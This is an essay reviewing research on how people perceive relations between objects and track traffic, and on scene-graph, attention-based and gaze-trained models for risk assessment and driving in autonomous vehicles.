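A scene graph can store its objects and connections in any order, but people seem to have a preferred order. In *The psychophysics of compositionality*, Sun, Firestone and Hafri (2025) borrowed a distinction from linguistics between figure objects and reference objects. People locate the figure object, which is usually smaller and more mobile, relative to the reference object, which is usually large and stable. A table, for example, is the reference object for a vase.

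In the first experiment, people read a sentence such as "The vase is on the table" and dragged pictures of the two objects into place. They moved the reference object (here, the table) first in 96.7% of trials, whichever object the sentence mentioned first. This could just reflect how people habitually arrange things, so the next experiments measured recognition. Participants saw one object appear on the screen, then the other, and decided whether the finished scene matched a description.

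Participants were faster when the reference object came first. When a picture replaced the sentence, they took 725 milliseconds on average, compared with 800 when the reference object came second. The advantage was already present when the gap between the two objects was only 100 milliseconds, and it stopped growing when the gap reached half a second. Sun and colleagues take the advantage at the shortest gap as a sign that participants were not deliberately guessing what would come next.

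The last experiment used two books that differed only in colour. When one lay on the other, people were faster if the supporting book appeared first. When one was only above the other, which book served as the reference depended on the grammar of the sentence. Across both cases, people took an average of 772 milliseconds with the faster order and 820 with the slower one.

In traffic, the natural reference objects would be the road, the lanes and the kerb, with vehicles located relative to them. It is harder to say what would happen with two moving cars of similar size. Sun and colleagues used only two objects at a time and obtained the effect by presenting them one after the other, whereas a driver usually sees both cars at once.

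### The case that relations come after seeing

The opposing view is that vision gives us objects with their features and positions, and we then judge how the objects are related. One conceptual argument for this view is that a phone in a basket and a knife in a cup share no shape, colour or texture that could be what "in" looks like. Hochmann and Papeo raise this objection in the title of a reply to Hafri and Firestone, "How can it be both abstract and perceptual?"

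This side has experimental evidence too. In *Are Abstract Relational Roles Encoded Visually?*, Petrov and Du (2024) cite studies in which people searched a crowded display for a pair of items in a particular relation. The search took longer with every extra item, which suggests that people had to attend to the pairs one at a time. If so, drivers at a busy junction probably could not rely on perceiving relations without attending to them.

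Speed also does not settle the question, because people can grasp the meaning of a picture extremely quickly. Participants in the phone-and-basket experiments might therefore have compared concepts rather than images. Hafri and colleagues reply that only 20% of participants in the first experiment and 15% in the second mentioned "in" or "on" when asked to guess the categories, and that these people did not show a stronger effect. This is evidence against a deliberate strategy, but weaker evidence against fast conceptual processing, which people may not be able to report. They also concede that their results do not fully distinguish between visual perception and visual memory.

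Petrov and Du also ran a new test of roles. Participants watched a short video in which a red and a blue animal either interacted, with one pushing or breaking the other, or rocked back and forth. They then saw a still picture and reported which side their assigned colour was on. The final analysis covered 15 people, each of whom did 768 of these trials and another 768 with spoken and written sentences in place of videos.

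Switching roles between the video and the picture made no detectable difference (p = 0.51), so the 6-millisecond delay found in 2018 did not reappear. However, people were about 11 milliseconds slower when the video and the picture both had clear roles than when one or both did not. Sentences had no such effect. Petrov and Du conclude that vision probably registers roles and needs time to assign them. They acknowledge that the animal that changed shape in the videos was always the patient, so people may have responded to the shape change rather than to the roles. The task also differed from the 2018 one, so the result is more a failure to extend the earlier finding than a direct refutation of it.

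Brocard, Voinov and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous Encoding of Event Roles in Hominids*, gave humans and other primates a role-switching task and found a significant effect on processing time. This makes it less likely that the 2018 result was a fluke. If animals without language register roles, then people don't need words to do it.

There is fairly good evidence that people register some relations quickly and without trying. The evidence that this happens in vision itself is weaker. Researchers can model drivers without settling that question, as long as they don't assume that drivers notice every relation on the road as easily as people see that a phone is in a basket.

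### Cutting traffic into events

Most of these experiments used still pictures or very short animations, but a drive lasts minutes or hours. Psychologists who study longer stretches of activity use the idea of an event model, which is a person's mental picture of what is happening here and now. According to *Bridging a Gap in Coherence*, a 2024 study of how people follow stories told in pictures, an event model contains the time and place, the characters, their goals and the causal relations between their actions. People keep this model in working memory.

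Event segmentation theory is a leading explanation of how people divide continuous activity into parts. It proposes that people use a mental model of the current event to predict the next few moments. They keep the model until its predictions start to fail, then update it and experience the change as a boundary between events.

Suppose a car on the left is keeping to its lane. A driver who has understood this needs to give it little attention, because a second later it will be in much the same place relative to the driver's own car. Then its indicator flashes and it drifts towards the line between the lanes. The driver's model of the car as keeping to its lane now predicts its position badly, so the driver replaces that model with one in which the car is moving into the driver's lane.

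Updating or enriching an event model appears to take extra processing. In *Viewers Actively Extract and Maintain Spontaneous Theory of Mind Representations in Dramatic Irony Scenes* (2026), some viewers knew a fact that a character did not. They looked for longer at the moments when the character's ignorance mattered, which is consistent with this idea. Drivers are in the same situation when they can see a cyclist and suspect that the driver of a turning van cannot.

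Event models give some support to the Xi'an group's plan to convert position readings into events such as "is changing lanes". They also include goals and causes, which a list of lane positions and distances leaves out. But the theory came from research on films, stories and everyday activities. It does not establish which events drivers pick out, or whether a car would drive better if it picked out the same ones.

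### What drivers remember of the cars around them

Gugerty (1997), in *Situation awareness during driving*, studied how well people keep track of other cars in a simulator that showed animated 3D traffic on a computer screen. He measured their knowledge directly, by asking them to recall where the cars were, and indirectly, from how they performed. People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. Gugerty inferred that drivers' knowledge of nearby cars is largely explicit, meaning they can report it.

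When there were too many cars to monitor, drivers used cues such as a car's location to concentrate on the ones that might become hazardous. They also remembered the positions of those cars better when they were actively driving than when they had less control. This is the best evidence for AIBA's idea of significance, at least for the links between the ego vehicle and other cars. It provides little evidence about whether drivers keep track of how those cars relate to one another.

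Drivers need time even to build a mental map of where other cars are. In a laboratory experiment, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and then placed the cars they remembered on a view of the road from above. The longer the clip, the closer they came to placing the right number of cars. People can tell who is kicking whom from a 37-millisecond glimpse of a picture, but that involves one relation between two people in the middle of the picture, while a driver has to look ahead, to both sides and in the mirrors.

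Drivers soon forget much of what they see. In another experiment, one minute after turning left at an intersection, drivers recognised 36.1% of the road users who had been relevant to the turn and 19.4% of those who had not. A theory of significance would predict this difference. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the recognition test had weaknesses and a driver has little reason to remember a cyclist who is already a street away.

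Driving skill affects what people report about a traffic scene. *Expert Drivers and Situational Awareness* (2017) compared paramedics, as expert drivers, with other drivers, controlling for memory, driving experience and age. The non-experts were better at reporting simple features, such as the presence of a blue car, but the paramedics were better at understanding the situation and predicting, for example, that a car might pull out into their lane. A test that counted remembered objects would have wrongly ranked the non-experts above the paramedics.

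Some researchers start by representing a driver's awareness as a network. In *Does advanced driver training improve situational awareness?*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues hypothesised that advanced training would give drivers more pieces of information in working memory and more connections between them. AIBA's picture of the driver is similar. But because the study chose to represent awareness as a network, it is not evidence that the mind stores it as one.

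### The field of safe travel

In an older account, a driver can manage without a detailed list of the objects in a scene. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths the car can take unimpeded. They pictured it as a tongue stretching along the road ahead. Parked cars, kerbs and oncoming traffic dent the tongue or cut it off, and the driver steers to keep the car in the middle of it.

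This field contains a smaller one, the minimum stopping zone, which is the stretch of road the car needs to stop. Drivers adjust their speed to keep the field comfortably longer than the zone. As the zone approaches the size of the field, driving starts to feel dangerous, and they slow down.

Gibson and Crooks concluded that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Suppose a driver has a clear field of 55 metres and likes it to be twice as long as the stopping zone. With a reaction time of one second and brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the zone at 50 km/h is about 28 metres, roughly half the clear field. Better brakes, at 9 metres per second every second, shorten the zone to about 25 metres. The driver can then speed up to 54 km/h, at which the zone is again about 28 metres and the ratio is back to two. The conclusion depends on drivers keeping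 the ratio constant, and a driver who stayed at 50 km/h would be safer.

On this account, objects matter for how they affect the field. A row of parked cars can count as one edge, and the driver need not register how many there are or which is behind which. That would explain why people can drive competently while remembering so little. In one simulator study, drivers in heavy traffic reported a higher workload and scored worse on tests of situation awareness than drivers in light traffic, but they did not drive any worse. However, they may have kept up their driving by trying harder, which would fit the higher workload. Gugerty's finding that recall and performance are positively correlated also suggests that drivers use at least part of what they remember.

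The field of safe travel also involves relations between objects. A ball rolling out between parked cars barely obstructs the road, so it shortens the field only for a driver who connects it with a child. *The "field of safe travel" revisited* (2017) accounts for such knowledge by proposing that drivers construct the field from both the space available for movement and their own mental image of the situation. This is a framework rather than an experimental result, but it seems to describe drivers more plausibly than a map of paths or a network of objects alone. The Xi'an framework is closer to this description than AIBA is, because it connects objects to drivable areas.

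### From cups and bowls to vehicles

A network of links would resemble human perception more closely if each link had a direction and a type, because people distinguish the supporter from the supported and the agent from the patient. AIBA reduces each link to a single number. The links would also have unequal weights, just as Gugerty's drivers gave some cars more weight than others.

Drivers are more likely to work out a few links between objects as they need them than to maintain a complete graph, in which every object is linked to every other. Nothing in this research suggests that they maintain one. The ego vehicle and ten other road users form 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs, or 110 links if direction matters. People who cannot recognise most of the relevant road users a minute later are unlikely to have stored all of these links.

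Recognising a relation may also let people skip some of the simulation that AIBA's designers attribute to them. Hafri and Firestone suggest that when a viewer sees an object inside a container, the mind may infer, without simulating the movement, that the two will move together. A driver who sees a trailer hitched to a car could do the same.

These findings about household objects may not apply to traffic. Hafri and colleagues suspect that, outside social interactions, people automatically see only relations that involve physical contact, and that this is why "above" and "next to" take more effort. Cars in normal traffic don't touch. People might still see "is following" automatically, as a social interaction, if they see vehicles as agents, as they do with darts that chase a disc. None of these studies tested this.

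"Must give way to" is a harder case because it depends on signs, road markings and law, and Hafri and colleagues expect automatic vision to be limited to relations that need little specialised knowledge. Practice might change that. Hafri and Firestone raise, as an open question, the possibility that athletes come to see a distance such as "within field-goal range" directly. An experienced driver might come to see priority at a junction in the same way. Hafri and Firestone also leave open how people represent relations within relations, such as a cat on a mat that is in a box. Traffic is full of such relations, such as a cyclist waiting for a van that is waiting for a bus.

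Hafri and Firestone recommend building relational structure explicitly into machine vision. The idea is worth trying because their evidence shows that people use such structure, but a computer does not share the limits that shaped human perception. It can easily store 110 links, so a driver's poor memory is no reason to give it fewer. A sparser network would be justified only if irrelevant links led the machine to make worse decisions, and only experiments on machines can establish that.

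## Building relations from sensor data: scene graphs and learned connections

Hafri and Firestone's advice to build relations into machine vision matters most if networks cannot find relations on their own. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) found evidence that networks struggled to do this. They trained a standard type of image network on pictures of small patterns. It quickly approached 100% accuracy at reporting whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. But when it had to report whether any two patterns were identical, more than half the training runs never got beyond guessing once the pictures were wider than 60 pixels, despite 20 million training images. The researchers concluded that the network stored templates for particular arrangements instead of learning the rule.

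*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which later networks solved problems that resembled their training data but did much worse on ones that looked different. It also reports success with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one. The 2018 failure was therefore not a fixed limit of this type of network. It also had little bearing on driving, which seldom depends on whether two objects are identical. "In front of", "left of" and "near" are spatial relations, which the 2018 networks learned easily.

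### A junction as a graph

Engineers can specify the relations between objects explicitly, in a scene graph, instead of leaving them to the network. A laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, developed a well-documented method for doing this with traffic scenes. Yu, Malawade and colleagues (2020) used it to assess the risk of lane changes in *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions*, and the laboratory then released a general tool. In *roadscene2vec*, Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) justify the approach by citing research suggesting that people identify risk by reasoning about how objects are related.

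An off-the-shelf detector finds the objects in each camera frame. The software then warps the frame into a bird's-eye view, estimates where each object is and applies fixed rules to pairs of objects.

Suppose the ego vehicle is slowly approaching a junction in a country where people drive on the right. A van is 7 metres ahead in the same lane, indicating right. A cyclist going straight on is 6 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. The traffic light is green.

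The distance rule has five bands: "near collision" (up to 4 feet, or 1.2 metres), "super near" (up to 2.1 metres), "very near" (up to 3.0), "near" (up to 4.9) and "visible" (up to 7.6). The van and the cyclist are √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 metres apart, so they are "very near". The direction rule applies only to pairs that are "near" or closer. If something is more than half a lane's width to the left or right of the ego vehicle, the lane rule assigns it to the left or right lane.

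| From | Link | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | visible | Ego vehicle | distance, 7.0 m |
| Cyclist | visible | Ego vehicle | distance, 6.3 m |
| Cyclist | very near | Van | distance, 2.2 m |
| Cyclist | to the right and rear of | Van | direction |
| Ego vehicle | is in | Middle lane | lane |
| Van | is in | Middle lane | lane |
| Cyclist | is in | Right lane | lane |
| Traffic light | controls | Middle lane | right of way |
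| Van | must give way to | Cyclist | right of way |

The Irvine rules cover only distance, direction and lanes, so the last two rows need additions. The last row needs a rule that a vehicle turning across a cyclist's path must give way, and the system has to recognise that the van is about to turn.

Fixed bands make the graph sensitive to small errors in distance. If the bird's-eye view overestimates the van's distance by 10%, it puts the van 7.7 metres away and the van's "visible" link to the ego vehicle disappears. The bands are also short, since a car at 50 km/h covers 7.6 metres in about half a second. Users of roadscene2vec can change the bands, but they need to know which distances to use.

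### Passing messages along the links

A graph neural network combines each node's description with those of its neighbours. Each node starts with a list of numbers, which in Yu and colleagues' system encodes only its type, such as car or lane. In every round, the network updates the numbers *h*(*v*) of each node *v*:

*h*′(*v*) = Φ₀ *h*(*v*) + Σ_r (1/|N_r(*v*)|) Σ_u Φ_r *h*(*u*)

The first sum runs over the kinds of relation *r*, and the second over N_r(*v*), the neighbours *u* that relation *r* joins to *v*. Dividing by the number of those neighbours gives their average. During training, the network learns Φ₀, which determines what a node keeps of its own description, and a separate Φ_r for each kind of relation. The relation names therefore let the network treat "must give way to" differently from "visible".

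Take one number per node instead of a list: 1 for the cyclist, and 0 for the van and the ego vehicle. Let Φ₀ be 1, and let the weights be 0.3 for "very near", 0.6 for "must give way to" and 0.5 for "visible". These values are invented, and the example ignores the other links. After one round:

- The van has 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9.
- The ego vehicle has 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25.
- The cyclist still has 1, because both neighbours started at 0.

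In the second round, the ego vehicle's number rises to 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.725. Without the give-way link between the van and the cyclist, it would be 0.575. A relation between two other road users has therefore changed the ego vehicle's description. AIBA's formulas, which used hand-set links, had no step for this.

Yu and colleagues' network then discards the nodes with the lowest learned scores and adds up the rest to describe the frame. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and labels the clip risky or safe.

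### Named links against images

Yu and colleagues trained and tested this system on people's ratings of the risk of lane changes in video clips. With 1,043 simulated clips, the graph system matched these ratings 95.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for an image network. With only 96 clips, the graph system reached 91.8%, while the image network fell to 71.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 78.2% according to its conclusion. After training in simulation, the graph system averaged 87.8% accuracy on 571 real clips recorded by Honda, and the image network averaged 70.3%.

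They also removed the message-passing layer, which cut accuracy from 94.3% to 86.7%. The nodes start with only their types, and positions enter the network only through the links, so without that layer the system had no information about where anything was. They took the drop as evidence for modelling relations, but it shows only that positions help.

Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction*, applied the method to crash prediction. On 306 simulated clips, half of them with collisions, the graph system scored 83.7% and an image network scored 68.5%. In another simulated set, the graph system predicted collisions 0.12 seconds earlier on average, the time a car takes to travel 1.7 metres at 50 km/h. On real dashcam footage of crashes, the graph system scored 70.1% and the image network 48.9%.

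The image network was a weak baseline because it worked from five frames at a time, shrunk to 64 × 64 greyscale pixels. For the dashcam footage, the researchers also had to calibrate the graph system's bird's-eye view separately for each clip. The graph system did best on this footage after they removed one of its two message-passing layers and enlarged the part that tracks changes over time. They inferred that changes over time had more to do with these crashes than the spatial layout did.

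### Letting the network choose the links

*RS2G* (Wang, Malawade and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, reports the most useful comparison. It keeps the graph but replaces the hand-written rules with a learned component that takes the types and positions of two objects and predicts which of 12 unnamed kinds of relation hold between them. The table gives each method's accuracy at separating risky from safe clips. The "always safe" column gives the accuracy of calling every clip safe, calculated from the number of clips of each kind.

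| Clips | Always "safe" | Image network | Named links | Learned links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 simulated | 82% | 73.2% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| 1,043 simulated | 86% | 71.7% | 91.4% | 97.1% |
| 1,361 real (Honda) | 89% | 60.4% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| 620 real (dashcam) | 52% | 48.9% | 67.2% | 68.3% |

Learned links did better every time, but on the Honda clips they barely beat a program that ignores the video. The Matthews correlation coefficient is a better measure when most clips are safe, because it gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. By that measure, named links did better on the smallest dataset (0.52 against 0.40) and learned links did better on the 1,043 simulated clips (0.88 against 0.72). These results are consistent with rules making up for a shortage of examples, though two datasets are weak evidence.

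The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues trained on the 1,043 simulated lane changes and tested on the dashcam footage, which contains many other manoeuvres. Named links scored 51.0%, no better than guessing, and learned links scored 66.3%.

The earlier success in moving from simulation to Honda's real clips, which this seems to contradict, was smaller than it looked. In the laboratory's later papers, those 571 clips include between 4.8 and 7.2 safe clips for every risky one, so if the labels were similar in 2020, always answering "safe" would have been right 83 to 88% of the time. When Malawade and colleagues repeated the transfer for collision prediction, the average Matthews coefficient was 0.33 for the graph system and 0.06 for the image network. Named links carried over to real lane changes better than images did, but only modestly.

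Designers still specify some distinctions by hand. *hia-gat* (2026), a system that rates the risk of each frame of freeway traffic, uses separate message-passing streams for conflicts along the road and conflicts across it.

### Driving after training with graphs

A system can recognise a risky clip without being able to drive. In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) tested three existing models in closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA. The models take in sensor data and a written route instruction and produce a path to follow. During further training, the researchers added a scene graph to the instruction as text, such as "bicycle_0 in direct front of" the ego vehicle. The graphs came from the simulator's own records, so they had no detection errors. After this training, the models drove without scene graphs.

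The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The control models had the same extra training without graphs. Schmidt and colleagues tried six ways of writing the graph into the instruction, and the last column gives the average result across all six.

| Model | Without graphs | Best of six with graphs | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
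| LMDrive | 41.5 | 51.8 | 47.4 |
| BEVDriver | 48.9 | 56.1 | 49.5 |
| SimLingo (different test routes) | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.3 |

A designer who doesn't try every format can expect gains closer to the average than to the best results, which are impressive for the two weaker models. BEVDriver gained 0.6 points on average, and three of the six formats made it worse. SimLingo, the strongest driver, had little room to improve.

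Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the relations themselves were responsible. LMDrive scored 44.1 with an empty graph, 46.0 with the road users listed but no relations between them, and 51.8 with the relations included. This is the best evidence that naming relations can improve driving. Like the Irvine experiment, however, it leaves open whether plain coordinates would have done as well, because the list gave each road user's type but not its position.

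LMDrive drove worse when the graphs contained more relations. Its score fell to 43.6 with graphs that included lanes, traffic lights and links such as "controls traffic of". This may be because the text was longer, as the full graph took about six times as many tokens (words or pieces of words).

LMDrive had also learned many relations without being given graphs. Schmidt and colleagues trained a simple program to identify relations from the model's internal activity. The program was right 77.2% of the time for the version of LMDrive that had never received graphs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training LMDrive with graphs raised this only to about 78%.

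A more powerful reading program detected one large change, in the "near collision" relation. Its score rose from 54.9%, which is almost unreadable, to between 61.9% and 80.1%, depending on the format. Naming a relation may help most when it is rare and dangerous. But the format that reached 80.1% also gave LMDrive the lowest driving scores of the three formats, so a clearer internal record of near collisions did not by itself improve its driving.

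Training a fourth model with graphs slightly reduced its path error in an open-loop test on real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, but raised its collision measure from 0.195 to 0.227.

### Weights without names

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can connect road users without any list of relations. In the planner *PlanT* (2022) and its successor, each road user enters as a box with a position and a class. The network computes a score for how much information each item should take from each other item, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the part of the network that plans the ego vehicle's path gives the van a score of 2, the cyclist 1 and a parked car 0, the van's weight is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67. The cyclist gets 0.24 and the parked car 0.09. The planning part then mixes in information from the three in those proportions. This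 process, called attention, repeats many times in successive layers.

*PlanT* outperformed systems that drove directly from sensor data, even when a separate perception module supplied it with noisy and incomplete object data. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report that *PlanT 2.0* achieved the best results at the time on three closed-loop simulator tests. These planners still divide the scene into objects, as people do, and omit only the names of the connections between them.

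Learning the connections requires many examples and gives designers less control over what the network learns from them. PlanT 2.0 learned from 500,000 scenes driven by a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data. Gerstenecker and colleagues exposed biases and shortcuts in the model by adding, removing and shifting objects, and they called for richer and less biased training data.

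Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) show in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that the weights are a poor measure of significance. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed the road users one at a time and reran PlanT 2.0. They counted a road user as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then checked whether the weights identified the same road users.

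On a straight road with one lane in each direction and one relevant road user, the weights identified that road user 98.3% of the time. At junctions this fell to about 85%, and where two road users were relevant, the weights identified only about 48% of them. Even with a stricter cut-off, only about a quarter of the road users the weights selected on straight roads were relevant, and about half at junctions.

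In one junction scene, the weights highlighted a car directly ahead that was leaving the junction, but not a vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path. The planner had responded to the crossing vehicle, since the removal test counted it as relevant. The weights therefore failed to explain the driving, which may have been fine. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that the bias towards the car ahead arises because PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate a program that sets its speed according to that car.

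The removal test can also miss relevant road users. If two pedestrians are crossing side by side, removing either one leaves the other in the way, so the test may mark neither as relevant.

Yu and colleagues had also offered learned scores as explanations, illustrating them with a clip in which the scores of two cars rose as the cars were about to collide. Given the results with PlanT 2.0, one well-chosen clip does not establish that such scores explain a decision.

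### What the names are good for

Named links are much easier to read than unnamed ones. In the Irvine comparison, the rules produced 16.5 links per graph on average, and the most accurate learned version produced 299, all unlabelled. An engineer can check a link such as "van must give way to cyclist" against the scene because its name states the relation. People can also search graphs with named links. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses roadscene2vec to find specific situations in driving video, such as a car ahead braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. *SGTA* (2026) stores traffic graphs in a database that a language model can query to answer questions about a video.

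A readable graph can still be wrong. If the detector misses the cyclist at the junction, the graph also loses five of its nine links and describes a van with nobody to give way to. PlanT would miss the cyclist too, because it also depends on a list of objects. An end-to-end network doesn't depend on such a list, so it can't lose the cyclist in this way, but it can still fail to respond to them.

Schmidt and colleagues avoid the problem by using graphs only in training. They also tested versions of LMDrive that received graphs while driving. With corrupted graphs, in the worst case missing 60% of their nodes and links, the average score was 47.3, compared with 46.9 for intact graphs. The model may be robust to corruption, as they suggest, but it could equally have made little use of the graph.

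No closed-loop test has compared named links with learned ones in the same planner. On present evidence, a network with accurate positions and plenty of examples gains little from named distances and directions, because it can compute them from the positions. Names seem more useful for training weaker models or training on small datasets, and for helping engineers inspect the result.

Right of way might be different, because positions alone do not determine who must give way. Two junctions can have identical geometry and opposite priorities. A named link would have the best chance of adding something here, but neither the Irvine graphs nor those of Schmidt and colleagues include a give-way link between road users.

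## Deciding what matters: attention, gaze and perceived risk

A driver among ten other road users has 110 possible links to consider and time to act on only a few. AIBA's designers set the significance of each link by hand. Another option is to derive the ranking from data on people. Many researchers who do this start with gaze, because a camera can record where a driver is looking.

### Sharp centre, coarse surroundings

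Sharp vision comes from the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. It covers about 2 degrees of the view, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. A driver looking at a gap between parked cars 20 metres ahead sees a patch about 70 centimetres wide in full detail. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022), a review of studies of driving, walking and flying, explains that the fovea takes up 1% of the retina or less but accounts for half of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images.

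Peripheral vision covers the rest of the view, with less detail and slightly poorer colour. Its main weakness is crowding, which makes an object hard to identify when other objects are close to it. A child alone on an empty pavement is easier to recognise out of the corner of the eye than a child among parked bicycles. People can still use peripheral vision to steer, follow several moving objects and get the gist of a scene. They often prefer it to moving their eyes, because the brain suppresses vision during eye movements.

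Wolfe, Sawyer and Rosenholtz's information acquisition theory, proposed in 2020, holds that each glance gives a driver a rough picture of the whole visual field, which is often enough to act on. When it isn't, it helps the driver choose where to look next, and the next glance adds detail to what the driver already holds in memory. This differs from a common view that attention is a bottleneck and that whatever a person does not select gets no further processing. If the theory is right, a record of where a driver looked contains only part of what the driver knew.

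Drivers can learn a lot from a single glance. *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, from MIT News, describes an experiment with 49 people. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed to see 220 milliseconds of a dashcam video to detect a hazard and 388 milliseconds to choose which way to swerve. Drivers aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605 milliseconds.

### Seeing without looking

Zivli, Wee and colleagues (2025), in *How much visual field loss can you tolerate on the road*, tested how much hazard detection depends on the fovea. Eight drivers watched two-second dashcam clips and reported whether there was a hazard on the left, on the right or nowhere. Software tracked their gaze and hid a circle wherever they looked. They could still answer correctly 80% of the time when the circle was 6.8 degrees across, much larger than the fovea. When the software instead hid everything outside the circle,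 it had to be 8.3 degrees across for them to do equally well.

Drivers also respond to some hazards that they never look at. Huestegge and Böckler (2016), in *Out of the corner of the driver's eye*, analysed the eye movements of 40 drivers who viewed photographs of traffic and pressed a key if they would brake or slow down. Drivers had looked at the hazard before 96.2% of key presses for severe hazards, but before only 40.3% of those for moderate hazards. Some of those presses may have been unrelated to the hazard, because drivers pressed the key for 15.1% of photographs with no clear hazard, compared with 45.4% of those with moderate hazards.

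The eye movements are better evidence. The jump that brought a driver's gaze to a severe hazard averaged 6.9 degrees, compared with 5.5 for a moderate one, although the two kinds of hazard were equally far from the starting point and equally conspicuous. Drivers must have picked up something about the danger before they looked at the hazard.

The pattern also appears on real roads. The drivers in Delft who forgot most road users within a minute of turning left wore no special equipment, but cameras in the car tracked their eyes. *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) reports that the drivers later recognised 18% of the road users who had never come within 10 degrees of their gaze. They picked only 6.7% of the decoy pictures, so they were not just guessing.

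Peripheral vision is still a poor substitute for looking at the road. Drivers who keep their eyes on a display low on the dashboard can stay in their lane, but they are bad at noticing when the car ahead suddenly slows.

### Looking without noticing

The opposite failure, looking at a vehicle but not reporting it, is more dangerous. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, had people drive up to a junction in a simulator and then asked them which vehicles were approaching. Across three experiments, drivers failed to mention an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions, often after looking straight at it.

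Robbins and colleagues suggest that some drivers make such errors because they notice the motorcycle and then forget it, though researchers usually attribute the errors to a lapse of attention. How long drivers looked at the motorcycle made no difference to whether they reported it, but those who made several head movements afterwards were more likely to fail to report it.

People can miss a child in the same way. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked for 1.5 seconds at a photograph taken from inside a car and judged whether the road was safe. One in ten did not report a child running towards it, and more than half missed a person standing beside it.

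These errors may be less common than the experiments imply. In *Did you look at the moose*, people who searched dashcam videos for hazards rarely missed one they had looked at. When they made a mistake, they had more often looked too late or not at all. These viewers answered while watching, whereas Robbins's drivers had to remember a motorcycle after looking the other way.

The most useful result for training a machine on gaze comes from the left turns in Delft. Using gaze alone, Stapel and colleagues could tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predictions of whether a driver would recognise a road user were right 72.8% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.7% they would have got by always answering "not recognised". Gaze is therefore a much better guide to what a driver considers relevant than to what the driver has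 taken in.

### Training a network on recorded gaze

Three public datasets show how researchers collect gaze data for this purpose. For DR(eye)VE, eight people wore eye-tracking glasses while driving on real roads, which produced 74 five-minute recordings. For BDD-A, people in a laboratory watched 1,232 short dashcam clips that each included braking. For DADA-2000, laboratory viewers watched 2,000 videos of crashes.

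Drivers seldom meet an emergency on the road, so the first dataset contains few emergencies. Laboratory viewers can watch hundreds of them, and several people can watch the same one. But the viewers are not driving, and Gugerty found that participants kept better track of potential hazards when they controlled the car.

A network learns from these data to turn a video frame into a heat map of where people would look. Training reduces the mismatch between the map and the recorded gaze, often with this measure:

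*D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

*P* is the share of gaze that viewers gave each part of the frame, and *Q* is the share that the network predicts. Suppose viewers split their gaze equally between the road ahead and the gap that the ball came out of, while the network predicts 90% road and 10% gap. The mismatch is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. On an ordinary frame, where viewers give the road 95% of their gaze, the same prediction has a mismatch of only 0.02.

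Drivers look at the road ahead in most frames, so a network can score well on average by always predicting that they look there. To counter this, the BDD-A dataset uses clips that include braking, and the model published with it was trained more often on frames in which people's gaze left its usual place.

The simplest way for a driving network to use the predicted map is to multiply the image, or the features extracted from it, by the map, so that parts people would ignore have less influence on the steering. A gentler way is to modify dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The modified version switches off more units in the regions people would ignore.

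### Braking for the brake light

One reason to do this is causal confusion, in which a learner ties an action to something that merely accompanies its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is on in nearly all the frames in which the driver is braking. A network can therefore reproduce the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on.

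It will do very well in an open-loop test, because the recorded driver switches the light on. In a closed-loop test nobody switches it on, so the car keeps driving when the ball rolls out.

Gaze could help because drivers do not look at the light to decide whether to brake. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the modified dropout in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*. In scenes the network had not seen in training, its steering error was 23.5% lower than with ordinary dropout. In closed-loop simulator tests, the car travelled 58.5% further between infractions. The closed-loop result matters more, since a network that brakes for the light would also have a low open-loop error. Neither result shows that gaze reduced causal confusion, because the network may have improved for other reasons.

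*GABRIL* (2025) addresses causal confusion by penalising a network in training when it concentrates on parts of the image that the human demonstrator did not look at. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, its gain over plain behavioural cloning was about 76% larger than the gain from rival methods. If a rival added 10 points to a driving score, GABRIL would add roughly 18. This is good evidence that gaze helps, though we can infer little from it about how safely the car drove.

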